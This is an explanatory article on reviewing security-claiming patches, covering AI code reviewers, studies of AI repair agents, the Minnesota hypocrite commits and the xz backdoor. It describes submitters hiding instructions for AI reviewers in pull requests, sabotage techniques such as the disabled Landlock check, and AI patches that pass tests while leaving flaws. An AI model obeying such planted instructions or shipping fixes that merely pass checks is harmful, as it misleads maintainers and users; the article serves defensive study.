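# How AI code reviewers should evaluate patches that claim to improve security

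## Pull requests and the AI systems that review them

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it goes in. This helps catch mistakes and gives reviewers a chance to stop harmful changes from people the project doesn't know. Language models now do a good part of that reading. Both models and people find it hard to judge a patch (a proposed change to a program's code or configuration) whose author says it makes the program safer. Such a patch often does, but it can also fix nothing, weaken a defence, or give its author more say over the project, and the author may make the same claim in every case. A reviewer's options depend on how a patch gets from its author into the program and what the reviewer can see along the way.

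### From submission to merge

Many projects keep their code on the website GitHub. To propose a change to one, such as a small web application, a contributor copies the project's repository (its files and their history), edits a few lines and saves the edits as commits, each with a short message. The contributor then opens a pull request, which submits the patch to the project with a title, a description and the commit messages.

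The diff lists the exact lines that the patch adds and removes, with only a little of the surrounding code. When a patch deletes a check on user input, a reviewer usually has to open other files to find out whether a second check exists. The description, taken broadly, is everything the submitter writes about the patch, and nothing forces it to match the diff.

Opening the pull request also starts the project's automated checks, scripts that build the program and run its tests. Each new commit updates the pull request and runs the checks again, according to GitHub's documentation. A passing run means that the program still works in the cases the test writers thought to check, which seldom include what an attacker would try. Dependencies, the packages of other people's code that the program downloads and relies on, are even harder to check. A short file lists their names and versions, and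 a one-line edit to that file can bring in thousands of lines of code that don't appear in the diff.

Most open-source projects accept outside contributions, but a vetted group of maintainers decides what enters the official code (Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*). On GitHub, a reviewer can comment, approve, or request changes. A request for changes is only advice unless the project requires reviews. If it does, a request from someone with write access blocks the merge until the same person approves, according to GitHub. Projects can also require approval from the "code owners" of particular files. The project's owners and administrators can merge without any approval.

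GitHub has a separate rule for code that its AI assistant, Copilot, writes. The person who asked Copilot for the pull request may approve it, but that approval doesn't count toward the required number of approvals.

### Vulnerabilities, and the tools that look for them

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner never meant to allow, such as reveal private data or run a stranger's commands. It can be very small. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI reviewers, gives an example in which the diff replaces one JavaScript function with another that has a similar name. The old function passes arguments to an external program as a list. The new one builds them into a command line for the system's shell to interpret, so anyone who controls an argument may be able to add a command.

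Two public catalogues provide a common vocabulary for such flaws. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record describes one vulnerability in particular software, under a number that anyone can look up. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) class names a kind of mistake, and a single class can cover thousands of CVE records. The swapped function belongs to CWE-78, operating-system command injection. CWE-89 is SQL injection, where an outsider's input becomes part of a database query, and CWE-416 is use-after-free, where a program keeps using memory it has already released. MITRE, the American nonprofit that maintains the CWE list, also ranks the most dangerous classes, and Melo and colleagues drew their test cases from the top ten for 2025.

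Static analysis looks for these mistakes by examining source code without running it. A typical tool applies written rules. For example, it might trace a value from a web form to a database query and raise an alert if nothing cleans the value on the way. The tool does not use the patch's description, which is an advantage when the description may be wrong, but it finds only patterns that someone has written a rule for. GitHub offers static analysis through its CodeQL engine to complement its AI reviewer, and an administrator can set the severity at which a finding blocks a merge.

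### What AI reviewers read, and what their verdicts do

An AI reviewer is a language model, often with tools for reading the repository, that comments on a pull request or decides whether to approve it. Products differ considerably in how much they can access and how much control they have over whether the change is merged.

By default, Copilot code review assists a human reviewer. According to GitHub, it examines the whole repository for context as well as the diff. It can also pull in material from issue trackers and incident systems through MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data). It skips some files, including log files and the files that manage dependencies, so it does not review a one-line edit that adds a new package. Projects can leave written instructions for Copilot in the repository. Copilot reads these from the submitter's branch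 so that authors can test changes to them, which means a pull request can alter the instructions for its own review. A human who relies on the result should look for edits to those files. Unless an administrator has changed the setting, Copilot posts a "Comment" review, which neither approves nor blocks the pull request, and GitHub tells users to add a human review.

OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* describes a broadly similar system. Codex reads the diff, follows the repository's guidance and posts an ordinary review that reports only problems in the two highest severity levels.

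A project can also build its own reviewer from a general coding agent, a model that works through a programming task in many steps, using tools. The project writes a workflow, a script that GitHub runs when some event occurs, and the workflow starts the agent with a prompt. Anthropic documents this setup for its agent, Claude Code. Claude Code can read a checked-out copy of the repository, but with a plain-text prompt it can't use a shell or GitHub's interface unless the workflow grants access. By default, only people with write access can trigger a run on a pull request, and other bots cannot. Findings go into a log unless the prompt and tools let the agent post them.

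The workflow's author therefore decides when the agent runs and what it may do. One developer of OpenWrt, an operating system for routers, has a cautious workflow that runs only when a trusted project member asks. It lets the agent search text and leave comments but not commit code. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* lists a stronger use, in which the agent's findings determine whether a change can proceed. The same guide warns projects to clean the text of pull requests and commit messages before the agent reads it, because a submitter could hide instructions to the model there.

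Specialised review apps such as CodeRabbit can take part in the merge decision. CodeRabbit's Automatic Approvals feature is off by default. Once a project turns it on, CodeRabbit requests changes when it finds a blocking problem and approves when its conditions are met, and its approval counts toward the required number. The conditions include a review of the latest commit, passing checks and, if the project sets one, a limit on risk. By default, authors can use a command to trigger an approval of their own pull requests, so a project that objects has to turn this off. No CodeRabbit setting requires a person to look at every change, so a project that wants this must require it in GitHub's rules.

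Anthropic made the opposite choice for its managed service, Code Review. Several agents examine the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem, and a further step checks their candidate findings against how the code behaves. Anthropic says the average review takes 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. A Copilot review at its default setting costs an estimated $0.25 to $5, plus computing time. Code Review always reports a neutral result, so it can't approve or block a pull request. A project that wants to block merges can build its own check using the counts of findings that the service publishes.

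### More code to review, and more of it from agents

Developers on GitHub merged 1.3 billion pull requests in the year to September 30, 2026, or roughly 108 million a month, according to company figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). The 2025 edition of GitHub's annual *Octoverse* report gave a monthly average of 43.2 million. Much of the recent growth comes from AI agents, which wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests in September 2026. That was more than 40% of the month's total, up from 17% in March.

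The growing number of contributions leaves people with a queue of pull requests to review. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* (2026) says the increase has strained several communities, and GitHub now lets maintainers cap the number of open pull requests. Zorz reports that six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, accept that AI-written code may improve but point out that a human still has to assess the extra volume.

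AI code review has also grown. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that by March 2026 Copilot had carried out 60 million reviews and accounted for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, and that more than 12,000 organizations ran it on every pull request. Copilot offered feedback in 71% of reviews and left no comment in the rest. A reader can't tell from an empty review whether the patch was sound or the model missed something. Copilot may not be the busiest AI reviewer, since Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub*, which counts public activity, put CodeRabbit ahead of it in spring 2026. Winaero reported in 2025 that an internal AI reviewer at Microsoft handled nearly 90% of the company's pull requests, over 600,000 a month.

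Anthropic's experience suggests why companies buy these tools. Its code output per engineer grew 200% in a year, and customers told the company that many of their pull requests get only a skim. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that after the company began using Code Review on nearly all its own pull requests, the share that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. These percentages don't show how often the comments were correct.

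### When a Copilot approval counts toward a merge

In 2025 GitHub said that responsibility for AI-written code rests with "the developer who hits 'Merge.'" It hasn't withdrawn that position, but since September 1, 2026, a model's approval can replace a colleague's.

According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every Copilot review now includes an approval assessment of whether the pull request is ready. The assessment does not affect the merge. Administrators can turn on a setting, off by default, that lets Copilot submit an actual approval, which counts toward the repository's required approvals. An enterprise can keep the setting off everywhere or let its organizations decide, and an organization can decide for all its repositories or let each one choose. A repository's administrators can also limit Copilot's approvals to certain file paths. New commits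 cancel Copilot's approval, as they would a person's, and someone must then request a new review. The feature is still in public preview.

So on a project that requires one approval and has this setting on, a patch can satisfy the rule without a second person reading it. The author might also be a bot. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests from bots, including its own coding agent.

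GitHub (2022) introduced a setting to stop people from using the site's automation to approve their own changes and merge code that nobody else had reviewed. It left such approvals valid by default to avoid breaking existing workflows. By contrast, Copilot's approvals count only if a project chooses to count them.

### Three jobs for a reviewer

"Review this pull request" can mean at least three things. The most familiar is finding accidental flaws. Here the author is honest and wants the bugs found, and the description helps by telling the reviewer what the code should do. GitHub has Copilot read linked issues because code can look fine by itself and still miss what the project asked for. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes GitHub's open benchmark for review agents, which is built on representative pull requests, most of them presumably from authors of this kind.

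Detecting deliberate harm is different from catching accidental mistakes, even when the faulty line is identical, because a hostile author chooses the description, the tests and the size of the diff with the reviewer in mind. The reviewer then has to check the description too, and relying on it is risky because it can change a model's verdict while the code stays the same. Melo and colleagues mention one deployed system, from the monitoring company Datadog, built specifically to detect malicious pull requests.

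Approving a patch requires a different judgment from finding flaws in it. A reviewer who approves is vouching that there are no serious flaws it missed, so it has to judge whether it has seen enough. Melo and colleagues observe that most research asks whether models write, detect or repair vulnerable code, and that the final decision has had less attention. They measure how often a reviewer rejects a harmful patch and, separately, how often the reason it gives is the actual vulnerability, since a reviewer can reject a dangerous patch over its style. Reviewers, including human ones, can also notice a possible vulnerability without rejecting the patch. Melo and colleagues cite a documented case in which a human reviewer raised a concern about leaking sensitive data, and the concern was dropped once the developer explained that the design was deliberate.

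## What a security claim asserts and how it can be false

A security claim is a statement in a patch's description that the change removes a weakness or strengthens a defence. Anyone who accepts the claim also accepts that a weakness exists, that this change removes it, that nothing else becomes less safe, and that the change does no more than the fix requires.

Developers of automatic repair tools use a shorter list of criteria. *SoK* (2025), a survey of their field, counts a security patch as effective if it fixes the given vulnerability, introduces no new bugs, and preserves the program's existing behavior. This definition assumes the vulnerability is real, because repair tools start from a flaw that somebody has already identified. A pull request reviewer may have only the submitter's claim that the flaw exists. The definition also has no separate test for unneeded changes, which matter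 more when the submitter might have a reason to hide something in the patch.

### Sound fixes and their lookalikes

Suppose a developer claims that a patch for an online shop stops customers from opening each other's invoices. If customers can do that without the patch, and the patch adds an ownership check everywhere the shop serves an invoice and changes nothing else, the fix is sound.

An incomplete fix might add the check to the website but miss the phone app, which fetches invoices by another route. The weakness is real, but the change doesn't remove it. The shop is probably a bit safer than before, though its owners may wrongly believe the problem is gone.

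In a mistaken hardening, the author wrongly believes that the change improves security. For example, the shop may already have checked ownership in a file the author never opened, so there was no weakness to remove. A redundant check does little harm, but if the patch also logs customers' login details so that staff can investigate misuse, it makes the shop less safe.

A weakening presented as a fix also leaves the program less safe, but here the author knows it. A reviewer usually can't tell from the diff whether the author knew, and doesn't need to. All four assertions are about the program, so a reviewer can reject a patch for removing a protection without accusing anyone.

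Unneeded changes are weaker evidence of bad intent than they might seem. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) manually reviewed developers' past security fixes to build a test for AI repair agents. Some fixes missed the root cause, and the researchers discarded them. More often, the fix worked but included changes unrelated to the vulnerability. Such changes still need their own review, since the security claim gives no reason to accept them.

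Unintentional defects are fairly common. Li and colleagues, cited in the 2025 survey, found that about 12% of security patches were defective, with 7% not fully fixing the vulnerability and 5% introducing a new one.

### AI-written fixes that pass the test

The usual way to check a repair is to run the patched program on an input that triggered the flaw in the original, often causing a crash. Shen and colleagues measured how much this check misses. They gave 11 AI agents 213 repair tasks in C and C++ from 32 projects. Each agent got the code, a crashing input and the error report.

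The researchers then tested the agents' patches more strictly, using newly generated variants of the crashing input that still triggered the same flaw in the unpatched program. They also ran harmless inputs and the projects' own tests to check whether the patched programs behaved as they did with a correct, hand-checked fix. The best three agents did as follows.

| Agent and model | Blocks the original crash | Blocks the variants too | Also preserves correct behaviour |
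|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |

The drop from the first column to the second comes from incomplete fixes. Between 15% and 22% of patches stopped the crash the agent had seen, but a similar input could still trigger the flaw. The further drop comes from patches that changed how the program handles legitimate input, which may or may not make it less safe.

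These failure rates don't apply to AI patches in general, because Shen and colleagues deliberately picked flaws whose cause lies away from where the program crashes, and those are harder to fix properly. Raising the budget from $5 per task to as much as $25 barely improved the results, and 67 of the tasks were not solved by any agent.

One of their examples, from an older set of tasks, is such a patch for mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby programming language that compiles a program and then runs the result. Because of a counting mistake in the compiler, the part that runs programs sometimes treated an ordinary value as a list and read memory it shouldn't have. mruby's developers corrected the count, but the AI agent instead added a check where the crash occurred. That stopped the reported crash, but other routines could still fail in the same way, and some inputs that didn't crash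 now silently produced wrong answers. A reviewer who relied on only the diff or only the test could miss these problems, because the added check looks sensible and the test passes.

Other researchers have found the same problem in other ways. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities. A review of the contest, also titled *SoK* (2026), includes two simpler agents for comparison. Claude Code produced 53 patches, and manual review found that 20 of them were wrong despite passing every automatic check. The same was true of 26 of the 57 patches from the other agent, MultiRetrieval. Some of these patches fixed only the path that led to the reported crash.

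*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used one AI agent to write patches for 101 known vulnerabilities and another to attack those patches. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent found a new way to reach the same flaw after the patch had blocked the original attack.

Human developers also leave gaps. The projects themselves later closed fourteen of the gaps that Iranmanesh and colleagues confirmed in official fixes, one of them nine and a half years after the first fix. With a single attempt at each repair, Claude Code blocked 42.1% of the test attacks that the official fixes let through and 78.1% of those that the official fixes stopped.

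Some evidence suggests that AI patches tend to be shallower than human ones. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI-written patches relied on minimal input checks and failed against simple attacks, while human-written fixes made more structural corrections. It also cites work on server and network configuration files, where a notable share of AI fixes passed the configuration checks but left the security problem in place without the scanner detecting it. A passing test is therefore good evidence that the patch stops the tested attack, much weaker evidence that it removes the weakness, and weaker still that nothing else broke. To address that last gap, *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) compares patched and unpatched programs on inputs that never caused a crash.

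### The hypocrite commits

Those authors, human or AI, were presumably trying to fix something. In August 2020, two researchers at the University of Minnesota, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, deliberately submitted flawed patches to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Kernel developers review patches by email, and a maintainer for each part of the kernel decides what to accept.

In *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)*, Wu and Lu (2020) described sending Linux maintainers three patches, each changing fewer than five lines. Each patch addressed a real but minor bug and would also have introduced a vulnerability. The researchers used false names and presented the patches as small bug fixes. If a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, the researchers planned to reveal the flaw immediately, ask that nobody apply the patch, and supply a correct one. By their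 account, the maintainers confirmed in all three cases that they would not go ahead with the flawed patch, and none of the flawed patches entered any version of Linux.

The bugs in the descriptions were real, and patches that short would hardly seem to do more than the fix required. What was false, by design, was the assumption that nothing else became less safe. But the researchers didn't present the patches as security improvements, so the experiment can't show whether a security claim makes reviewers more careful or less. It tested how closely maintainers read a short, dull bug fix from a stranger. (The author of the xz backdoor, by contrast, spent years earning the project's trust.)

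The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, accepted the paper with scores in the top 5% of submissions. After Lu posted the abstract on Twitter in November 2020, a group of security researchers sent the conference's chairs a letter titled *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*. They objected that the study appeared to have experimented on the kernel's developers.

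Wu and Lu consulted their university's ethics board only afterwards, and it decided that the work was not human-subjects research. The conference's programme committee later concluded that the board had received too little detail about the experiment. According to its statement, IEEE S&P (2021), the committee never settled whether the developers counted as human subjects, but agreed that the study broke the accepted guidelines for computing research. The study deceived people, didn't debrief them, and risked putting bugs into critical software. The committee thought that an experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as informative.

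The researchers explained in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), published by the University of Minnesota, that they kept the study secret because maintainers who knew about it would have been on the lookout for bad patches. Any test of reviewers faces this difficulty, but someone in charge can agree to a test without warning everyone who might take part. When a reader of the Linux news site LWN, in *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), compared the study to the fake phishing emails that employers send to staff, another replied that someone senior has to authorize those. Wu and Lu (2021) similarly wrote, in the letter withdrawing their paper, that they should have sought the approval of the community's leaders first.

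### The ban and the re-review

In April 2021 the same research group began sending new patches, which kernel developers found poor. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, suspected another experiment. On April 20 he called for rejecting everything from the university, and the next day he proposed removing the group's earlier work as well. *Revertion of all of the umn.edu commits* (Kroah-Hartman, 2021) listed 190 changes to undo and 68 more that needed sorting by hand, and described the group's submissions as "almost universally wrong."

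The Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board's *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, published on May 5, 2021, covers 435 commits, nearly all of them by the university's research group. Kernel developers re-reviewed the commits and found that 349 were correct, 39 needed fixing, and 25 had problems that other developers had already dealt with. The remaining 22 were mostly obsolete or came from before the group existed. The researchers said that the April patches belonged to a separate project, and that everything apart from the hypocrite commits was a sincere attempt to fix real bugs.

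Pavel Machek (2021), a kernel developer, accepted that the group had deceived people in 2020 but saw no deception in 2021. He pointed out that an April 29 message proposing more removals still accused the university's contributors of bad faith. He asked whether the kernel community owed them an apology too.

The Board asked the University of Minnesota to appoint an experienced developer to check patches before they went out, and warned that its patches would get a "chilly reception" until it did. The Board also promised a guide to good practice for researchers. The university accepted the findings in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) and added a visiting student's email address that the Board had missed.

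### What the kernel's reviewers caught

Wu and Lu's account implies that maintainers were ready to accept three flawed patches until the researchers stopped them. The Board reviewed the emails and gave a different account.

The Board found five patches under the false names. The maintainer accepted one, which Wu and Lu had meant to be harmful but which was valid because they had misunderstood how that part of the kernel works. Reviewers judged three others incorrect. In two cases they suggested a correct approach, and in one the maintainer was patiently teaching someone he took for a beginner. The fifth was a genuine but incomplete fix that one of the researchers had accidentally sent under a false name. By then the developers knew the name was fake, and they ignored the patch. The Board concluded that the developers had "caught, or ignored" every invalid patch and that the review process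 had worked as intended.

The IEEE S&P conference committee called the paper's account of the patches ambiguous and in some cases misleading, and said that the experiments didn't support its main claims. But the committee also noted that the kernel developers had turned down the three buggy patches for reasons "not necessarily related to the bugs themselves." If developers ignore a patch because the sender's name is fake, the patch stays out, but that doesn't show that anyone would have found the flaw.

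The Board's account of what happened to each patch is probably closer to the truth than Wu and Lu's, because it is more detailed and the committee's findings cast doubt on theirs. The Board's conclusion about the review process is harder to accept, since three flawed patches are too few to show either that kernel review is reliable or that it's easy to fool. The group's ordinary patches are a much larger sample, and more than 60 of them passed review and turned out to be wrong, though no one was trying to deceive the reviewers.

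### The case for extra scrutiny

If false claims are this hard to spot, perhaps security patches should get a stricter review than other changes. The argument is that these patches touch a program's defences, so a mistake in one does more harm; that they are urgent, so reviewers are tempted to hurry; and that few reviewers can judge them, so an ordinary review is likely to miss something.

I find none of the premises false, exactly, but each supports less than it seems to.

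Many security patches change defences, but so do plenty of other patches. The hypocrite commits were presented as minor bug fixes, so a rule that gave extra scrutiny only to patches labelled "security" would have missed them. Kernel developers seem to have drawn this lesson. The day after the ban, they began debating whether to change how they accept "trivial" patches, and in that discussion Christian Brauner (2021) noted that the amount and quality of review vary greatly across the kernel. This supports closer review of any change to sensitive code, whatever its author calls it.

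The most serious objection in the argument is to the premise about urgency. If the fix is real, users stay exposed until the review ends. The risk can be greater in an open-source project, because a public patch may show attackers where the flaw is. Figures from Li and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the tradeoff. If 5% of security patches introduce a new flaw and extra review catches half of those, it prevents one new flaw for every 40 patches it delays. That could justify a delay of an hour but not a month, depending on how dangerous the unpatched flaws are.

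Fixes are often slow anyway. Shen and colleagues cite figures from Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, showing that vendors took 52 days on average to fix a vulnerability in 2021. Bai and Wu (2023), in *Towards More Effective Responsible Disclosure for Vulnerability Research*, also observe that vulnerability reports can face significant delays. One could argue that another day hardly matters after such delays, or that users have already waited long enough.

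The objection is strongest for incomplete fixes. A patch that closes one of two holes is usually better than no patch, so a project can merge it and keep the report open. Waiting makes more sense when reviewers worry that the patch weakens something else, since merging it could leave users worse off than the original flaw did. Reverting patches too readily can also harm users. During the Minnesota affair, one LWN reader defended immediately reverting every suspicious commit to protect users, but most of those commits were correct, and reverting them all would have brought old bugs back. According to another LWN commenter, Kroah-Hartman dropped each revert once reviewers found the original change valid.

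Good evidence supports the premise that few reviewers can judge these patches. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes expert review as usually reliable but too laborious for the current backlog of vulnerabilities. Less expert reviewers may judge a patch by how it is presented. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese et al., 2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two AI-written patches for each of four real vulnerabilities. Besides correctness, participants valued a clear explanation of how the patch fixed the problem. The researchers then falsely told them that a human had written one of the two patches. Most ignored this, but some switched to the supposedly human patch. The study measured preferences, so it doesn't show how often such reviewers would approve a bad fix.

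But a shortage of experts is also a reason not to demand more of them. The Board called the time of reviewers and maintainers the resource "in shortest supply" in the kernel community, and more than 80 developers took part in its re-review, time they could have spent on other patches. A second approval from someone who can't judge the patch adds little but delay. A cheap, quick AI reviewer could ease both problems if it checks the code rather than just relying on the description.

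## Patches that give their author trust or control

A patch can do exactly what its description says and still be risky. Suppose a contributor to an online shop's code offers to handle its vulnerability reports because the current contact takes weeks to answer, and submits a patch that replaces the contact's email address with their own. The complaint may be fair, but merging the patch would let the contributor learn about flaws in the shop before its maintainers do.

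A self-serving change is one that gives its submitter authority, access, an exemption, or less scrutiny in future. Reviewers can identify one by checking what the submitter could do after the merge that they couldn't do before. The submitter's motive doesn't matter, because reviewers can rarely see it and an honest person may later lose control of their account. Many self-serving changes are routine, so the term isn't an accusation. Good work also leads maintainers to trust its author, but that alone doesn't make a patch self-serving, since every accepted patch would then qualify.

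Practitioners differ on how much the author's identity should matter. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) describes an industry meeting where several participants said they assume any commit could be malicious. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants in a government meeting four months later stressed knowing who made the software and whether to trust them. The two views are fairly compatible for patches that give their author trust or control. The effect of such a patch shows that someone has to decide whether to trust the author, and that is hard to decide without knowing who the author is.

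### Where self-serving changes occur

Many of these changes are small edits to files outside the program's own code, so a reviewer looking for bugs may skim them.

| What the patch changes | What its author can gain | An innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| List of maintainers or code owners | Power to approve or merge changes | The author already does the work, and someone on the list has left |
| Address for vulnerability reports | Early knowledge of flaws, and the chance to sit on them | Nobody answers the old address |
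| Signing keys and credentials | The ability to publish releases that users' software accepts as genuine | A key has expired, or the release manager has retired |
| Exemptions from tests or scanners | Code that fewer checks examine | The check keeps raising false alarms |
| Release scripts | Control over what goes into the files users download | A new version of a build tool broke the script |
| A dependency the author controls | A way to change the program later from outside the project | The author wrote the package for this purpose and knows it best |

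A reviewer can often check whether the innocent reason for a patch is true. For example, a developer of the programming language PHP removed a fuzz test for Oniguruma, a library that PHP used to ship its own copy of. A fuzz test feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs to find ones that break it. In a message that appears in Android's *Update git submodules*, the developer explained that PHP no longer included the library and that Oniguruma's developers now did their own fuzzing, and linked to the configuration for it. A reviewer could check both claims in public code.

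### The xz backdoor: earning trust, 2021–2022

xz is a compression tool that many Linux systems include, and other programs use its library, liblzma. Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009 as an unpaid hobby. Between 2021 and 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan became his co-maintainer and then hid a backdoor in two releases. On affected servers it would have let the attacker run commands without logging in. The programmer Russ Cox put together a dated history of the attack, *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Collin gave his own account in Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), named after the small project that xz belongs to.

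Jia Tan's first patch, on October 29, 2021, added a settings file for text editors. A second, a month later, fixed an apparent problem with building identical programs from identical source code. In February 2022 Collin merged a patch that slightly hardened liblzma by making it check for missing values. Cox considers the early patches harmless even in hindsight, and a reviewer who read them line by line would have been right to accept them.

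The same account's 2021 patch to another project, libarchive, deserved more doubt. It replaced a function for printing text with one long known to be less safe, and nobody noticed at the time, according to a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor*. The diff showed the swap, so a reviewer who knew both functions could have asked what the project gained from it.

In April 2022, someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining on xz's mailing list that one of Jia Tan's patches still hadn't been merged. Collin, the maintainer, had already merged four of Tan's other patches. Over the next two months, Kumar and another correspondent, Dennis Ens, pressed him to hand the project to someone else. Collin replied on June 8 that long-term mental health problems, among other things, limited what he could do. Three weeks later he wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer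 already." Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities, since their email addresses don't appear elsewhere online, even in data breaches.

The most important review decision of these years was whether to trust Jia Tan, and much of what influenced it wasn't in any diff. Collin had received sound patches from Jia Tan and help outside the mailing list, and strangers kept telling him that he was failing his users.

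Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, found that Jia Tan contributed more documentation and translation than program code over the whole period. Such work draws little scrutiny but keeps the contributor's name in the project's history. They also report that Jia Tan tried to replace xz's test framework with a library of their own. That would have been a self-serving change of the last kind in the table, because Jia Tan would have controlled the tools for testing everyone's code.

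### The xz backdoor: gaining control, 2022–2023

Collin made some of the decisive changes himself. On November 30, 2022, he replaced his address for bug reports with one that forwarded to both him and Jia Tan. The change was announced in the release notes for XZ Utils, the software's formal name. By December 30, Jia Tan could commit directly to the repository.

Neither step strictly meets the definition of self-serving, because the person who gained didn't submit the change. The same goes for a patch that Collin sent to the Linux kernel in March 2024, which listed both men as maintainers of the kernel's xz code. Cox sees no sign that Collin meant harm, though Jia Tan may have suggested the patch. It's safer to ask who gains from a patch, because a reviewer who asks only what the submitter gains would miss all of these cases.

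Jia Tan also took over the releases. Cox dates the first to March 18, 2023, when version 5.4.2 came out. But in his commit-by-commit review on Tukaani's website, Collin says that he built and signed the download files for 5.4.2 and that Jia Tan built those for 5.4.3 to 5.4.6, which suggests a slightly later start. Collin later checked Jia Tan's files and found nothing malicious.

On March 20, 2023, Jia Tan edited xz's entry in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects and reports the bugs it finds, so that the reports went to Jia Tan. The entry is in Google's repository, so xz's reviewers may not have seen the diff. Anyone who did would have seen a new address belonging to someone with commit rights. Glendowne (2022), in *Integrating jul-to-slf4j into OSS-Fuzz*, told another project that its main contact had to be an established committer, a condition Jia Tan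 met.

In June, a contributor named Hans Jansen sent patches that let liblzma pick the fastest version of a checksum function when a program starts. Collin reworked the patches and Jia Tan merged them. The backdoor later relied on this feature. Jansen, who has no other presence online, returned in 2024 to ask Debian, a major Linux distribution, to adopt the backdoored version. Even so, Przymus and Durieux think it is unclear whether the patches were part of the plan.

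Nothing in Jansen's diff was harmful by itself, but a reviewer could have asked whether the speed gain was worth the added complexity. Collin eventually decided it wasn't and removed the feature in version 5.6.2. According to the release notes, which Stivanin copied into an openSUSE update request, he removed it because the benefit was too small, not for security reasons.

On July 7 Jia Tan turned the same feature off in the fuzzing builds, saying it didn't work with a tool for detecting memory errors. Google's fuzzers would therefore no longer test a part of the program that users received. Cox thinks this may well have been innocuous on its own, though it laid groundwork for the attack. The change was public, and a reviewer could have tested the stated reason by building the program with the feature on. But confirming the conflict would only have shown that turning the feature off was convenient,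 and the project would still have needed another way to test the code.

### The xz backdoor: attack and discovery, 2024

In January 2024 Jia Tan moved xz's website to a GitHub service they controlled. On February 23 they added the hidden code, disguised as compressed test files. Nobody can read such files in a diff. According to a note in the repository that predates Jia Tan's involvement, people had made many of the test files by hand, and no better source existed than the files themselves.

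Freund (2024), which disclosed the attack in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, says that no test in version 5.6.0 used the new files. If so, a reviewer could have asked what they were for. But Collin's review says that xz's test script automatically picks up files in that folder, so a test would decompress them once they were added. Collin's account is more specific, and it suggests that a rule against unused test files wouldn't have helped. Asking for the program that generated the files might have. Collin says he kept a related change in case someone later supplies proper files together with their generator.

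The files did nothing until an altered build script activated them. Jia Tan put that script into the release download on February 24 but never into the repository, so a person or an AI reviewer could have read every commit without seeing it. The extra file didn't look odd in the download because projects like xz normally add several generated files when they package a release.

Comparing the download with a clean build would have been a better check. Collin had done this once before, when he noticed incorrect ownership and permission data in the files Jia Tan had prepared for version 5.4.5. He compared them with a copy he had built, found no other problem and allowed the release. The same comparison for 5.6.0 would probably have exposed the altered script.

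#### The disabled sandbox

The next change was a false security claim in the sense used in the previous section. Landlock is a Linux feature that limits what a program can reach, so an attacker who takes over the program can do less damage. The xz build first compiles a tiny test program to check whether the system supports Landlock. On February 26 Jia Tan committed what the message described as a fix for this test, which had relied on the presence of a single file. The fault was real, and Collin says people on the project had already discussed the need to correct it.

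But the new test contained a stray full stop in the version for CMake, one of xz's two build systems. The test program could never compile, so the build always treated Landlock as missing and left the sandbox out, with no visible failure. The commit lists Collin as the person who applied it, and Cox thinks he probably overlooked the typo. XZ Utils (2024) listed the change among the build fixes in version 5.6.1.

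Here the whole sabotage was in the diff. A reviewer could have caught it without spotting the full stop, by building xz on a system that supports Landlock and checking whether the sandbox came on. That is much easier than finding a hidden payload, and the description pointed to this test. Nobody seems to have run it until the attack became public. On March 30 Collin committed a fix, noting that the sabotaged check had never enabled the sandbox, and Velvindron (2024) posted both commits to the mailing list where the disclosure had appeared. Jia Tan's reason for this change remains unclear, since the sandbox protects the xz command and the backdoor was in the library.

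There can be honest reasons to turn off xz's sandbox. Raiskup (2025), in *Consider building with --disable-sandbox*, asked Fedora to consider building xz without it. The title named the protection to be removed, so Fedora's developers could weigh the loss before deciding.

In hindsight, observers have also suspected an apparently innocent edit from March 2024, in which Jia Tan shortened the instructions for reporting vulnerabilities in xz. Collin says he had already asked for the project's other reporting templates to be simpler and thought this edit was reasonable too.

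#### How Freund found it

ssh, the program that administrators use to log in to servers, doesn't use liblzma. Several distributions had modified it to work with systemd, which manages a Linux system's services and did use liblzma, and this indirect dependency gave the backdoor its way in. On February 29 a developer proposed to remove the link between systemd and liblzma as part of a general effort to trim dependencies. The proposal made no claim to stop an attack, yet Cox thinks it would have defeated this one, and systemd's developers merged it on March 5.

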